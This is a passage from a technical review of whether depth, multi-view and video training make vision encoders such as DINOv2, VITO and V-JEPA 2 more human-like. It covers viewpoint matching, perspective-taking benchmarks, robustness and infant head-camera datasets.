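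### Why good depth went with poor matching

Every encoder matched points less well as the views moved apart, but some declined much more than others. Stable Diffusion was slightly better than DINOv2 when the views were within 30° of each other, and no better than CLIP when they were more than 90° apart.

Across all 26 encoders, scores on the single-image tasks correlated with one another, with coefficients above 0.82. They correlated much more weakly with scores for matching across wide angles.

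El Banani and colleagues found a likely reason in the mistakes Stable Diffusion made on chairs. When two chairs faced roughly the same way, its features matched each leg to the corresponding leg. When the chairs faced different ways, it matched legs to the wrong legs and seat corners to the wrong corners, but rarely a leg to a corner. Its features seem to record both the kind of part and its place in the picture, as in "chair leg, on the right". Seen from the other side of the chair, the leg on the right of the picture is a different leg. Similarly, with aeroplanes, the model confused the left and right tail fins when the viewpoints were far apart, but not the upright fin, which has no twin.

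Estimating depth from one photograph doesn't expose this problem, because a network can judge how far away a chair leg is without identifying which leg it is. El Banani and colleagues conclude that these encoders are consistent within a view but lack a consistent 3D representation. This doesn't necessarily make them unlike people, since Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn proposed in the 1970s that human shape perception may consist of many view-specific representations linked together.

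Depth training may have helped a little with matching. On photographs of rooms taken from angles more than 60° apart, MiDaS had the best matching score of any encoder, at 14.3%, compared with 12.1% for the DINOv2 model of the same size. Both scores are low, and the gap is too small to support a strong conclusion.

Newer encoders have brought modest gains on both depth and matching. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* reports that a depth estimator built on DINOv3, Meta's 2025 successor to DINOv2, gets 96.4% of pixels in the NYU rooms within the same margin. On NAVI, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 64.4% correct matches for the largest, seven-billion-parameter version, only 4.3 points above DINOv2. Newer encoders trained on captions still do poorly.

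In *SOCO*, Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much encoders confuse repeated parts. They marked points on objects from 100 categories and scored each encoder twice, once for finding any part of the right kind, such as a wheel, and once for finding the exact part, such as the front left wheel. DINOv2 dropped from 78.9% to 60.4% under the stricter rule, and DINOv3 from 69.7% to 55.5%. In another test, the encoder only had to choose among the repeated parts, and guessing would have scored 41.2%. DINOv2 reached 71.9% and DINOv3 76.0%, so these encoders contain some information about where a part belongs on the object. Stable Diffusion scored highest, at 76.8%, which is surprising after its sharp drop at wide angles and suggests that this test and the wide-angle test measure somewhat different things.

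Having the encoder process several images of a scene together can remove much of the weakness. In *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025), DINOv2's matches drifted as the angle between views grew, while the multi-view version kept its error low even at extreme angles. So 3D training has the most room to improve on training with photographs alone in handling wide changes of view, and the least in estimating depth from a single image.

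### Judging what another viewer can see

A network that represents depth well might still be unable to reason with it. Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The 3D-PC* using visual perspective taking, the ability to work out what someone in another position sees. They used its simplest form, deciding whether one thing is visible from the position of another.

The team fitted Gaussian-splatting models to videos of everyday objects and imported the resulting scenes into Unity, a game engine. They placed a green camera and a red ball in each scene and rendered it from many viewpoints. In the depth-order task, the observer decided whether the camera or the ball was nearer. In the visibility task, the observer decided whether the ball was visible from the green camera. Unity stores the position of everything in the scene, so it could supply the correct answers for both tasks. Both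 tasks used the same 94 test images, so a difference in scores between them can't be due to the images.

Ten people did the depth task and twenty did the visibility task, each after 20 practice examples. They were right 74.7% of the time on depth order and 86.8% on visibility. The paper's abstract overstates the visibility result by calling people "nearly perfect".

Networks showed the opposite pattern. The study covered 327 networks, including image classifiers, self-supervised encoders, Stable Diffusion, and the depth-trained MiDaS and Depth Anything. The team fitted linear probes to almost all of them. On depth order, 15 networks fell within the range of human accuracy and three did better than people. On visibility, the best network, a transformer called BEiT, was right only 53.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3, the vision-language models of the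 time, scored 50% to 52%, even with 20 worked examples in the prompt.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also did better on depth order, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation for visibility was weaker, at 0.34. Networks that recognize objects better therefore tend to contain more readable depth information, even without any 3D training, but that information helps little in judging lines of sight.

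The poor probing result doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder lacks 3D information. Whether the camera can see the ball depends on where they both are, which way the camera points and what stands between them. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the encoder's features, so it could fail to predict visibility even if the encoder represented each of those facts separately.

Fine-tuning is a fairer test because it adjusts the whole network. The team fine-tuned the 317 networks from a standard software library, using up to 7,480 images from other scenes. Afterward, 97% of these networks beat people at depth order, and four reached human accuracy on visibility. Some of the fine-tuned networks also made errors similar to people's.

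This success depended on a shortcut. For a new test of 100 images, the team kept the viewer still and moved the green camera and the ball step by step across the picture, past an object in the middle. The line of sight between camera and ball was clear at first, then blocked by the object, then clear again. An observer who imagines a straight line from camera to ball can do this easily, but one who relies on their size and position in the picture will often be wrong. People scored 87%. The best network scored 66%, and networks in general fell back to about chance. Even the 66% may be partly luck, since the best of 300 observers guessing at random on 100 yes-or-no images would be expected to get about 64 right.

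Only three people took this last test, so their average is a rough estimate, but it nearly matches the score of the twenty people who did the basic task. Maps of the pixels that most affected the networks' answers showed that the networks had located the camera and the ball. Linsley and colleagues infer that the networks judged visibility from features such as size and position, but could not establish exactly how.

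The study probed the depth-trained networks but did not fine-tune them. Their training did not make visibility linearly readable, which counts somewhat against the idea that learning depth is enough. But with fine-tuning, a depth-trained network might still learn to follow lines of sight, even though the other networks learned a shortcut. Testing this would bear more directly on the 3D argument than anything in the original study.

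### Perspective taking in newer models

Vision-language models are no longer at chance on questions about what someone else can see. In *SpatialToM*, Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested them on scenes from a household simulator that contained a second character. When asked to pick out the one object this character could see, Gemini 4 Argon was right 82% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. The images and questions differ from those in the 3D-PC, so these scores can't be compared with the human score of 87% there.

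They have more trouble working out how a scene looks to someone else. Developmental psychologists treat this as a separate ability, which children acquire later. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pictures of a room seen from above, with a person standing in it and a letter or number on the floor. The symbol could read differently from another viewpoint, as a 6 becomes a 9. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly judged whether the person could see the symbol 99% of the time when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, and at least 81% of the time at every other angle. When it had to name the symbol as the person saw it, its accuracy ranged from 28% to 57%.

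In earlier experiments, people stayed accurate on this task but took longer as the angle between the two viewpoints grew, as if they were turning the scene in their minds. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best when the viewpoints were the same or opposite, and worst in between. A rule such as "swap left and right if the person faces me" would produce that result.

Models from later in 2026 show the same gap. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that a version of GPT-5.6 answered 81% of spatial questions correctly from the camera's position but 56% from the position of someone in the picture. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84% and 48%. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that people scored 87.4% on perspective taking in the City-Cube benchmark, while the best model tested scored 51.9%. On general knowledge questions, the gap was only about five points.

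Models struggle partly because they have trouble recovering the layout of a scene from images. When Yin and colleagues replaced the videos with written records of where everything was, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy across all their tasks rose from 61% to 87%. Some of the difficulty remains without images. Prunty and colleagues also gave their models a task in which a person on the far side of a grid asks for an object. The models were more accurate when the grid was drawn in text characters than when it was a picture, but they failed in the same conditions. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models could often work out what another person knows, and could rotate text with above-chance accuracy, but failed badly when a question required both.

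Xiao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to draw arrows on the picture marking another person's front, left and up directions before it answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 54% on questions about that person's viewpoint, and from 45% to 56% on questions about an imagined observer's viewpoint. When they rotated the drawn arrows by 90° and changed nothing else, accuracy for imagined observers fell by eight points, so the model was evidently using the arrows.

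Vision-language models learn from large amounts of text, and some also learn from video, so their results are better evidence of how networks use spatial information than of what photographs alone can provide.

### Encoding 3D structure and using it to recognise objects

A network could fail at perspective taking, which is a demanding use of 3D structure, and still recognise objects by their shape. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) tested recognition in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They rendered 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. Some images included shading and the shadows that an object casts on itself, and others showed shape only through the outline. People and several networks then classified the objects by shape and by texture.

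People were much better than every network at classifying by shape. The difference was smaller when the images included shading and shadows, so these cues reduced the networks' texture bias. This supports the 3D argument because it shows that networks can benefit from information about a surface's form as well as its outline.

However, shading helped people mainly when the object appeared from an unusual angle, where the outline is hard to interpret, while it helped networks mainly with ordinary views. Baker and colleagues argue that people use shading to infer an object's 3D structure, whereas networks treat it as a surface pattern, much like texture.

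That interpretation is plausible, but there are others. People may already have recognised nearly everything in the ordinary views, leaving little for shading to improve. Web photographs also contain far more ordinary views than unusual ones, so networks trained on them may use shading correctly only in the kinds of view that were common in training. If so, training on many views of each object should shift the benefit of shading towards unusual angles, as in people.

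These results change the evidence needed for the second and third steps of the 3D argument. The second step is that learning to predict 3D signals makes a network encode shape. A high depth score after 3D training is weak evidence for this, because DINOv2 also scores high without 3D training. Stronger evidence would be an improvement over a photograph-trained encoder of the same size, preferably across wide changes of view, where photograph-trained encoders also do worse than people at picking the odd one out.

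The 3D-PC gives reason to doubt the third step, that a network which encodes shape will use it. Fine-tuned networks that beat people at judging depth order still used a shortcut to judge visibility. This doubt applies only partly to recognition, because knowing which of two objects is nearer involves much less 3D information than knowing how a surface curves. Probes alone can't show whether a network uses the shape it encodes. An experiment has to change the 3D information and check whether the network's answer changes with it, as Xiao and colleagues did by turning the arrows.

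## Learning from ordinary video

Video is the easiest of the 3D training signals to collect, since it needs no depth sensor and no measured camera positions. A three-second video of a cat crossing a room has about ninety frames. The cat may turn, stretch, walk into shadow or pass behind a chair leg, and the camera may move too. Every frame still shows the same cat, so any two can form a pair for contrastive learning without anyone labelling them.

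In contrastive learning on photographs, cropping imitates a change of distance and recolouring imitates a change of lighting. No such alteration can show the far side of a cat's head, but a later video frame can. Two frames also differ in ways that have little to do with 3D structure, such as motion blur or a change in the light, and a network trained on them may benefit from any of these differences.

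### How VITO learns from pairs of frames

Early networks that learned from video did poorly on still pictures. Linear probes on several of them reached at most 62.6% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap with a method called VITO. It trains a ResNet-50 that processes one frame at a time, so researchers can test it in the same way as an encoder trained on photographs.

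For each training example, the software picks frames at random from a 2.56-second clip. Two frames picked this way are on average about 0.85 seconds apart, a third of the clip's length. The software then crops each frame and randomly flips, blurs or recolours it, as in training on photographs.

VITO uses larger crops than usual, covering at least 40% of the frame. In training on ImageNet, a crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture, which works because one object usually fills much of it. Video frames show a wider scene, so two small crops might show a dog and a lamp, and the network would learn to represent them alike.

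A ResNet-50 turns each crop into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the picture, and ordinarily averages them. VITO adds a small network that gives every region a weight. These weights form an attention mask and add up to 1. If h_ij is the feature vector at row i and column j, and m_ij is its weight, the pooled vector is

ĥ = Σ m_ij h_ij

VITO does this at two stages of the ResNet, joins the two results and passes them through another small network to get a final vector z. The mask for a frame depends on that frame alone, so it cannot track movement. The network has to learn which kinds of content usually persist from one moment to the next and also distinguish a clip from others. In one example, the mask gave more weight to a bird than to its background, which was also stable but probably less distinctive.

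The loss, called InfoNCE, turns training into a matching problem. Let z₁ and z₂ come from two moments of one clip, and let n₁, n₂ and so on come from other clips in the batch. The dot product of two vectors measures how well they match. Then

loss = −log [ exp(z₁·z₂) / (exp(z₁·z₂) + Σ exp(z₁·n_k)) ]

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct partner among the candidates. Suppose there are three other clips, whose dot products with z₁ are 2, 1 and 0. If z₁·z₂ is 5, the probability is 0.93 and the loss is 0.07. If z₁·z₂ is only 2, the probability is 0.40 and the loss is 0.92. Training therefore gives frames from the same clip more similar vectors and frames from different clips less similar ones. Without the other clips, the fraction would always equal 1 and the network would learn nothing.

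Standard video collections turned out to be poor training data, so the team built its own, called VideoNet. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they retrieved 5,000 clips whose titles contained the class name or a synonym. They kept only clips that lasted at least ten seconds and in which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave the class as its top prediction for at least one of the first 100 frames. About 1.18 million of the 5 million clips remained.

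### VITO's robustness and agreement with people

Much larger encoders have appeared since 2022, so VITO's scores no longer stand out. The comparison is still useful because it tests ResNet-50 encoders that were trained in different ways. In the table, MoCLR was trained with a contrastive method on ImageNet photographs, and the adversarially trained network was trained to resist deliberate attacks. The two middle columns show the percentage correct on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, for the clearest frame of each group and for the whole group, which extends ten frames either way. The last two columns compare each network with people on four kinds of altered image.

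| Encoder | Clearest frame | Whole group | Difference from human accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 67.7 | 52.4 | 0.215 | 0.329 |
| MoCLR | 64.7 | 50.0 | 0.190 | 0.335 |
| Supervised, ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 68.4 | 51.7 | 0.203 | 0.330 |
| Adversarially trained | 65.2 | 51.6 | 0.178 | 0.389 |
| VITO | 70.6 | 57.2 | 0.157 | 0.422 |
| R3M | not reported | not reported | 0.392 | 0.054 |

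VITO led the supervised network by 4.8 points on whole groups, but it already led by 2.9 points on the clearest frame. Its accuracy fell by 13.4 points from the clearest frame to whole groups, compared with 15.3 for the supervised network and 13.2 for DINO, which learned from photographs. VITO was therefore the most accurate of these networks, but not clearly the most stable over time. The test also uses video frames, which VITO's training images may resemble more closely than ImageNet photographs do. Training on video isn't enough to do well, though, because two earlier video-trained encoders, VIVI and CycleContrast, scored only 36.5% and 30.1% on whole groups.

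Parthasarathy and colleagues used ImageNet-3DCC to measure how much accuracy each network lost when depth-based effects such as fog corrupted the photographs. At the highest severity, VITO lost about ten points less than the supervised network. But VITO was also about ten points less accurate on clean photographs, at 66.2% compared with 76.1%, so the two networks were probably about equally accurate on the most heavily corrupted images.

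VITO also matched people's ClickMe importance maps well. Its agreement with them was 47.7% of the agreement between people, compared with 34.4% for the supervised network and 45.5% for a network trained directly on human importance maps. However, these scores come from different kinds of map. The team used attention masks for VITO, which show where the network pools its features, and the usual pixel-sensitivity maps for the other two networks. VITO's mask learns to favour whatever stands out in a clip, which is often the main object, and people tend to place their marks there too. VITO's 2.2-point lead over the network trained on human maps is therefore weak evidence that it uses more human-like features to name objects.

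The error-consistency test used line drawings, cue-conflict images, blurred images and images with added noise. VITO's 0.422 is the best score in the table, but it is a "ceiled" score, which usually means that the raw score has been divided by the consistency between people. It isn't comparable with the human value of 0.43 given earlier, which is a raw score from a different set of tests.

The networks rank in the same order by error consistency as by closeness to human accuracy. Because a mismatch in accuracy limits error consistency, some of VITO's advantage may simply reflect its closer match to human accuracy. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so VITO's lead of 0.033 over the adversarially trained network is uncertain. Its lead of 0.093 over the supervised network is more substantial. The paper does not report shape bias, although the test included cue-conflict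 images.

Learning from video does not guarantee agreement with people. R3M was trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, by comparing frames across time and matching clips with descriptions, but its error consistency was only 0.054. Parthasarathy and colleagues included R3M because earlier work had found that it matched people and neural recordings well on moving scenes. They attribute its low score to Ego4D, which covers few of the ImageNet classes. That explanation is plausible, since a linear probe on R3M identified only 13.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network that rarely recognises objects can't share people's pattern of success and failure, so the result is weak evidence about whether R3M represents shape.

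### Whether 3D structure explains VITO's results

VITO's training did not use labels directly, but the ImageNet classifier that filtered VideoNet had been trained on more than a million labelled images. The filtered clips centred on the same 1,000 classes that the tests use. Filtering probably didn't make the network favour shape, because a supervised ResNet-50 relies heavily on texture and would tend to keep clips in which texture identifies the object. But it could have helped VITO recognise the test objects, and higher accuracy can itself raise error consistency.

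Another weakness of the test of agreement with people is that the classifiers may have been trained on the originals of the test images. According to the paper, the team trained each network's final classifier on ImageNet validation photographs, and the images shown to people were altered versions of validation photographs. This overlap could help every network on blurred or noisy images, but it would most help a network whose representation changed little under blur or noise. The sentence about validation images may be a mistake, since the paper's appendix describes training the classifier for the other robustness tests on the ordinary training photographs.

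The team also changed parts of VITO one at a time to see which of them mattered. They measured the effects mainly on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to, and scored the overlap between predicted and correct regions. On the PASCAL segmentation test, the changes had these effects:

- **Training data:** VITO scored 75.5 after training on VideoNet, 73.6 on AudioSet and 71.8 on YouTube-8M. MoCLR scored 72.8 on VideoNet.
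- **Crop size:** Raising the minimum crop from 8% to 40% of the frame added 1.7 points.
- **Attention mask:** The mask added only 0.2 points at a single stage of the ResNet. Using two stages with masks added a further point.
- **Clip length:** Clips of 2.56 seconds scored 1.0 point higher than clips of 1.28 seconds. Lengthening them to 3.2 seconds made little difference.

The clip-length result is the best evidence that VITO benefits from change over time, since the experiment varied only how far apart the frames could be. But a longer clip includes more of every kind of change. Objects turn further and reveal more of their surfaces, and they also bend, blur and move into different light. Most pairs of frames are less than a second apart, so few would show opposite sides of an object. Encoders trained on photographs are weakest at such large changes of view.

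A control for 3D structure would need video that changes over time without revealing depth. Sliding a window across still photographs would produce such clips, because everything in the picture would shift by the same amount. If VITO trained on these clips agreed with people as well as it does now, its success could not depend on parallax or new views of objects. The published ablations don't include this comparison or measure agreement with people. VITO's results therefore support the claim that a well-designed video method can make an image encoder more robust and somewhat more human-like, but they don't establish that 3D structure is the reason.

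### Predicting the hidden parts of a video

Newer video encoders often learn by predicting missing parts of a video instead of matching frames. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder, reconstructs the missing pixels. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a family of encoders that predict a representation of the missing patches rather than their pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta scaled this method to a billion-parameter encoder trained on more than a million hours of video.

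V-JEPA 2 divides a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides many of them. The encoder processes the visible blocks. A second network, the predictor, receives the encoder's output and the positions of the hidden blocks, and produces a vector pᵢ for each hidden block i. Meanwhile, a slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct vector tᵢ. The loss is the average absolute difference between them over the set M of hidden blocks:

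loss = (1/|M|) Σ |pᵢ − tᵢ|

The slowly changing copy helps prevent the encoder from giving every block the same vector, without pushing other clips away. Assran and colleagues argue that predicting representations lets a network learn how an object moves without using capacity on unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass.

VITO's InfoNCE loss rewards an encoder for producing the same vector at two moments, so the encoder can lose information about what changed between them. V-JEPA's predictor, by contrast, has to predict what is at a particular place at a particular time, so it needs information about position and movement. This is closer to the kind of prediction that might teach 3D structure, but it doesn't always require depth. For example, the network can fill a gap in a brick wall by continuing the pattern of bricks.

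Learning from video gave V-JEPA 2 a large advantage at recognising motion, but none at naming objects in still pictures. The Something-Something test contains short videos of people handling objects, with 174 labels such as pushing something from left to right. V-JEPA 2 reached 75.3% on it, compared with 50.7% for a DINOv2 of similar size that processed each frame separately. On ImageNet photographs, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.6% and DINOv2 86.1%. V-JEPA 2's training was not all video, though. A quarter of its training examples were ImageNet pictures, each repeated to make a motionless 16-frame clip.

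### Depth and 3D structure in video encoders

V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, but depth is not easy to read from its features. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to estimate depth in the NYU photographs of rooms. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder had a typical error of 0.642, about twice the 0.309 of DINOv3, which learned from photographs.

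They suspected the loss was responsible. V-JEPA 2's loss covers only its predictions about hidden blocks, so its vectors for visible blocks don't have to describe what is at those positions. In V-JEPA 2.1, the loss also covers the visible blocks, with most weight on those near hidden blocks. The table shows the effect of this and later changes, starting from a smaller V-JEPA 2 with 300 million parameters. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

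| Version | Depth error | ImageNet accuracy | Something-Something accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.682 | 82.2 | 72.8 |
| Loss on visible blocks | 0.474 | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| Loss at several layers of the encoder | 0.463 | 80.8 | 72.1 |
| 142 million photographs and a new mix of video | 0.418 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| Separate input stages for photographs and video | 0.415 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| Two billion parameters | 0.365 | 84.8 | 76.1 |
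| Final training at higher resolution | 0.307 | 85.5 | 77.7 |

More than half of the improvement in depth came from changing the loss, with no change to the video. The finished encoder was about as good as DINOv3, but by then its training included 142 million photographs, so the result doesn't show that video is the better source of depth information.

The second row is especially relevant to whether a network that encodes 3D structure uses it to recognise objects. Depth became much easier to read, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost ten points. Applying the loss at several layers restored most of that accuracy and left depth nearly unchanged. How easily depth can be read and how well the network recognises objects can therefore change independently, at least in this family of encoders.

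Estimating depth from a single picture is also a limited test of what a video encoder has learned. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether frozen encoders represent a scene consistently across frames. They trained a small transformer to take the features of four frames from a clip and estimate each pixel's depth, the camera's position in each frame, and the location of every visible point in one shared set of 3D coordinates. The clips showed objects from the CO3D dataset and larger, cluttered scenes from the DL3DV dataset.

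The first V-JEPA was slightly worse than DINOv2 at depth in both collections but better on the other two measures. Its error in locating points was 0.439 for objects and 1.576 for scenes, compared with 0.559 and 2.814 for DINOv2. Learning from video how views relate could explain this pattern, but so could seeing several frames at test time. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because V-JEPA processed many frames together, while DINOv2 processed each one alone and only the small transformer connected them.

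Video generators did better still. On objects from CO3D, WAN2.1-14B had a point error of 0.284, close to the 0.262 of Fast3R, a network trained specifically to reconstruct 3D points. On scenes from DL3DV, WAN2.1-14B had a lower error than Fast3R, 1.051 compared with 1.379. Fast3R had trained on CO3D but not on DL3DV, which helps explain why it lost its advantage on scenes. Even so, a network trained only to generate ordinary video can contain detailed information about 3D structure. This supports the second step of the 3D argument, that predicting such signals leads a network to encode shape. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the generators use this information to recognise objects.

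### Robustness and human agreement in newer video encoders

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four video encoders of the same size on damaged Something-Something clips. V-JEPA 2.1 kept the most accuracy under five of six kinds of damage, including snow, pixelation and noise. V-JEPA 2 came second overall, ahead of VideoMAEv2 and Google's VideoPrism. The V-JEPA encoders' training data included Something-Something videos, but the ranking was the same on a separate collection of kitchen videos. The original V-JEPA performed much like V-JEPA 2 with about a tenth of the training data, so the amount of video is unlikely to explain the result.

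When the team removed large parts of each clip, VideoPrism's representation hardly changed, with a similarity above 0.98 to that of the full clip. But its accuracy at identifying actions fell to 2.7%, while V-JEPA 2.1 still identified 46.1% of them. A representation can therefore be stable because it has lost the details that distinguish one action from another. Any method that mainly rewards similar representations of two views runs this risk.

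These results favour predicting representations over reconstructing pixels, but they don't show that video makes a network more robust than photographs do, because all four encoders learned from video and were tested on naming actions. Nobody seems to have published a shape-bias score for V-JEPA 2 or V-JEPA 2.1, or measured either model's error consistency with people on altered pictures of objects. Both encoders accept still pictures, so researchers could run these tests with existing images and human data.

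Learning to fill gaps evidently doesn't produce human-like errors by itself. Among the image encoders that Athreya and Malladi tested on silhouettes, BEiT and a masked autoencoder had the lowest error consistency, and both had learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs. V-JEPA might do better because it predicts a different target and learns from motion.

Researchers have also compared video encoders with people on judgements other than object recognition. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on people's choices of the odd one out among three social videos. Because the network learned from human judgements, any resulting agreement with people isn't evidence about ordinary video training.

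*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders that had received no such human guidance. The test used Physion, a set of simulated scenes in which objects fall, roll or collide. After watching the first 1.5 seconds, the observer predicts whether two marked objects will touch. The researchers froze V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, all with about 300 million parameters, and trained small networks on their features to make this prediction. They compared the networks' answers with those of about 100 people on each of 1,200 clips.

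V-JEPA 2 was right 73.2% of the time, almost the same as people at 74.2%. VideoMAEv2 scored 67.7% and DINOv2 66.9%. But V-JEPA 2 gave a different answer from the human majority on 26.4% of clips, whereas the majorities of two random halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. The kappa between V-JEPA 2 and people was 0.484, compared with 0.906 between the two halves. Agreement between the halves is high partly because the majority answer of about 50 people is much steadier than one person's answer, so it would be too strict a standard for an individual observer.

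Li and colleagues calculated kappa from the answers rather than from whether they were correct, so these values do not measure error consistency. They can be roughly converted because two observers who give the same answer to a yes-or-no question are either both right or both wrong. Using the average accuracies, error consistency with people is about 0.32 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.28 for both VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2. By this estimate, V-JEPA 2 was slightly closer to people than DINOv2, which was trained on photographs, and VideoMAEv2 was no closer than DINOv2.

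On the clips people found hardest, where fewer than half of them were right, human accuracy averaged 30.7%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something in these scenes misled them. V-JEPA 2 avoided the human mistake but did no better than guessing, scoring 50.4% on the same clips.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, and DINOv2 on still photographs. V-JEPA 2's advantage over DINOv2 depended on the kind of scene. It was 14.9 points more accurate on scenes with linked objects, where it also beat people by 11.8 points. On falling dominoes, its video training gave it almost no advantage. It scored 58.2% and DINOv2 scored 57.5%, while people did about ten points better than either network.

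## Learning from what infants and newborn animals see

V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, about twice what a person sees in a waking lifetime. Infants learn to see from a few thousand hours a year, mostly in one home, and nobody picks out the useful parts for them. Researchers have put small cameras on infants' heads and trained networks on the recordings to find out whether a network can develop human-like vision from the same experience. If it can, that experience and a general learning method are enough; if not, the recordings may lack something, or the network may be learning from them in the wrong way.

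### SAYCam and BabyView

Most of the early work used SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children who wore a camera for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) gives the totals as 221 hours for child S, 141 for child A and 137 for child Y. The video is only 640 by 480 pixels and often blurred, and its narrow vertical field of view tends to cut off the child's hands.

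Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, set out to fix these problems. BabyView contains 868 hours of sharper video from 31 families, with children from 5 months to just over 3 years old. The camera is mounted on a safety helmet and has a field of view of 100° vertically and 75° horizontally, enough to capture a parent's face and the toy in the child's hands in one frame. Researchers can also estimate how the head moved from the camera's gyroscope and accelerometer, which could help with learning 3D structure because video alone leaves the scale of a scene ambiguous.

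A head camera points where the child's head points, which is a fair guide to where the child is looking. According to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), about 80% of children's gaze falls within 20° of the centre of the picture. The sample is less representative. In 24 of the 31 BabyView families, at least one parent has a graduate degree, and parents choose when to record. At ten waking hours a day, all of BabyView amounts to only about three months of one child's experience, and child S's recordings to about three weeks.

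### What networks learned from SAYCam

Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained a separate small CNN on each child's video. They cut the video into 288-second episodes, about 2,800 for child S, and trained the network to classify each frame by the episode it came from. Like slow feature analysis, this task favors representations that ignore fast changes in the pixels and capture what persists, such as the objects and the room.

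They then froze the network and trained linear probes on 58,000 labelled frames from child S's video, in 26 categories such as cat, chair and computer. The network did better than contrastive networks trained on the same video, including one that treated neighbouring frames as pairs, and sometimes beat the same architecture trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on the other two children's video also did well on these frames, although their training video did not show child S's home.

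Useful categories can evidently emerge from one child's video. But the episode task rewards the network for learning anything that stays constant for five minutes, including the carpet and the colour of a parent's jumper. When Orhan and colleagues mapped the image regions that led the network to answer "cat", these usually extended well beyond the cat, so the network may have relied partly on the surroundings. An episode is also more than a hundred times as long as VITO's clips, and the task doesn't require the network to work out how an object turns or how far away it is.

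Orhan and Lake continued this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023). Long and colleagues say that research on children's recordings up to that point had partly succeeded, but that the networks still performed well below those trained on selected photographs.

*Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with recordings from neurons at early, middle and late stages of the pathway that monkeys use to identify objects. According to the summary in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, contrastive networks predicted the neurons' responses as well as networks trained on labels did, and better than networks trained to predict depth or the next video frame. The match was weaker but generally held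 up when a version of the contrastive method was trained on SAYCam. The weaker result for depth prediction is awkward for the 3D argument, although matching neurons is a different test from recognising objects by shape.

Training on SAYCam also seemed to help networks resist adversarial attacks. Kong and Norcia (2021), in *Are models trained on temporally-continuous data streams more adversarially robust?*, drew on evidence that chicks recognise objects more flexibly after seeing them move continuously. On the 26-category frames, networks first trained on SAYCam resisted attacks better than networks first trained on ImageNet, and this held for several training objectives. The continuity of the video may not be the reason, however, because the two groups had learned from entirely different pictures. The test frames also came from SAYCam, so they resembled what the SAYCam networks had been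 trained on. Attacking both groups on pictures from neither source would be a fairer test.

### Better recordings brought little improvement

Long and colleagues expected BabyView's sharper and more varied video to produce better networks than SAYCam's. They trained DINOv2 from scratch on several datasets and tested the frozen encoders on ImageNet classification, depth estimation in the NYU photographs of rooms, and segmentation.

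| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Depth error | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 1.4 | 0.886 | 0.5 |
| SAYCam | 52.5 | 0.518 | 21.1 |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2 | 0.526 | 22.0 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours | 53.3 | 0.511 | 22.5 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3 | 0.505 | 22.8 |
| Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 54.4 | 0.525 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet | 77.6 | 0.456 | 34.7 |
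| Meta's selected photographs | 84.5 | 0.307 | 44.5 |

Models trained on BabyView recognised objects no better than models trained on SAYCam, and doubling the amount of BabyView video hardly changed the result. Training on Ego4D, which was filmed by 931 adults, left almost the same performance gap, so the child's point of view isn't the cause.

The gap between children's video and ImageNet is much smaller for depth than for recognition. Compared with the untrained network, training on the largest set of children's video gave about 89% of the reduction in depth error that ImageNet gave, but only 68% of the gain in recognition. Part of the depth result is due to the probe, which was a more powerful network than the linear one used for recognition. Still, a child's surroundings seem nearly as good as ImageNet for learning the layout of a room, but much worse for learning to tell a thousand kinds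 of object apart.

DINOv2 treats each frame as a separate photograph, so this experiment discarded the frame order and the motion-sensor readings, the parts of the recordings that the 3D argument depends on.

### A different training task on the same recordings

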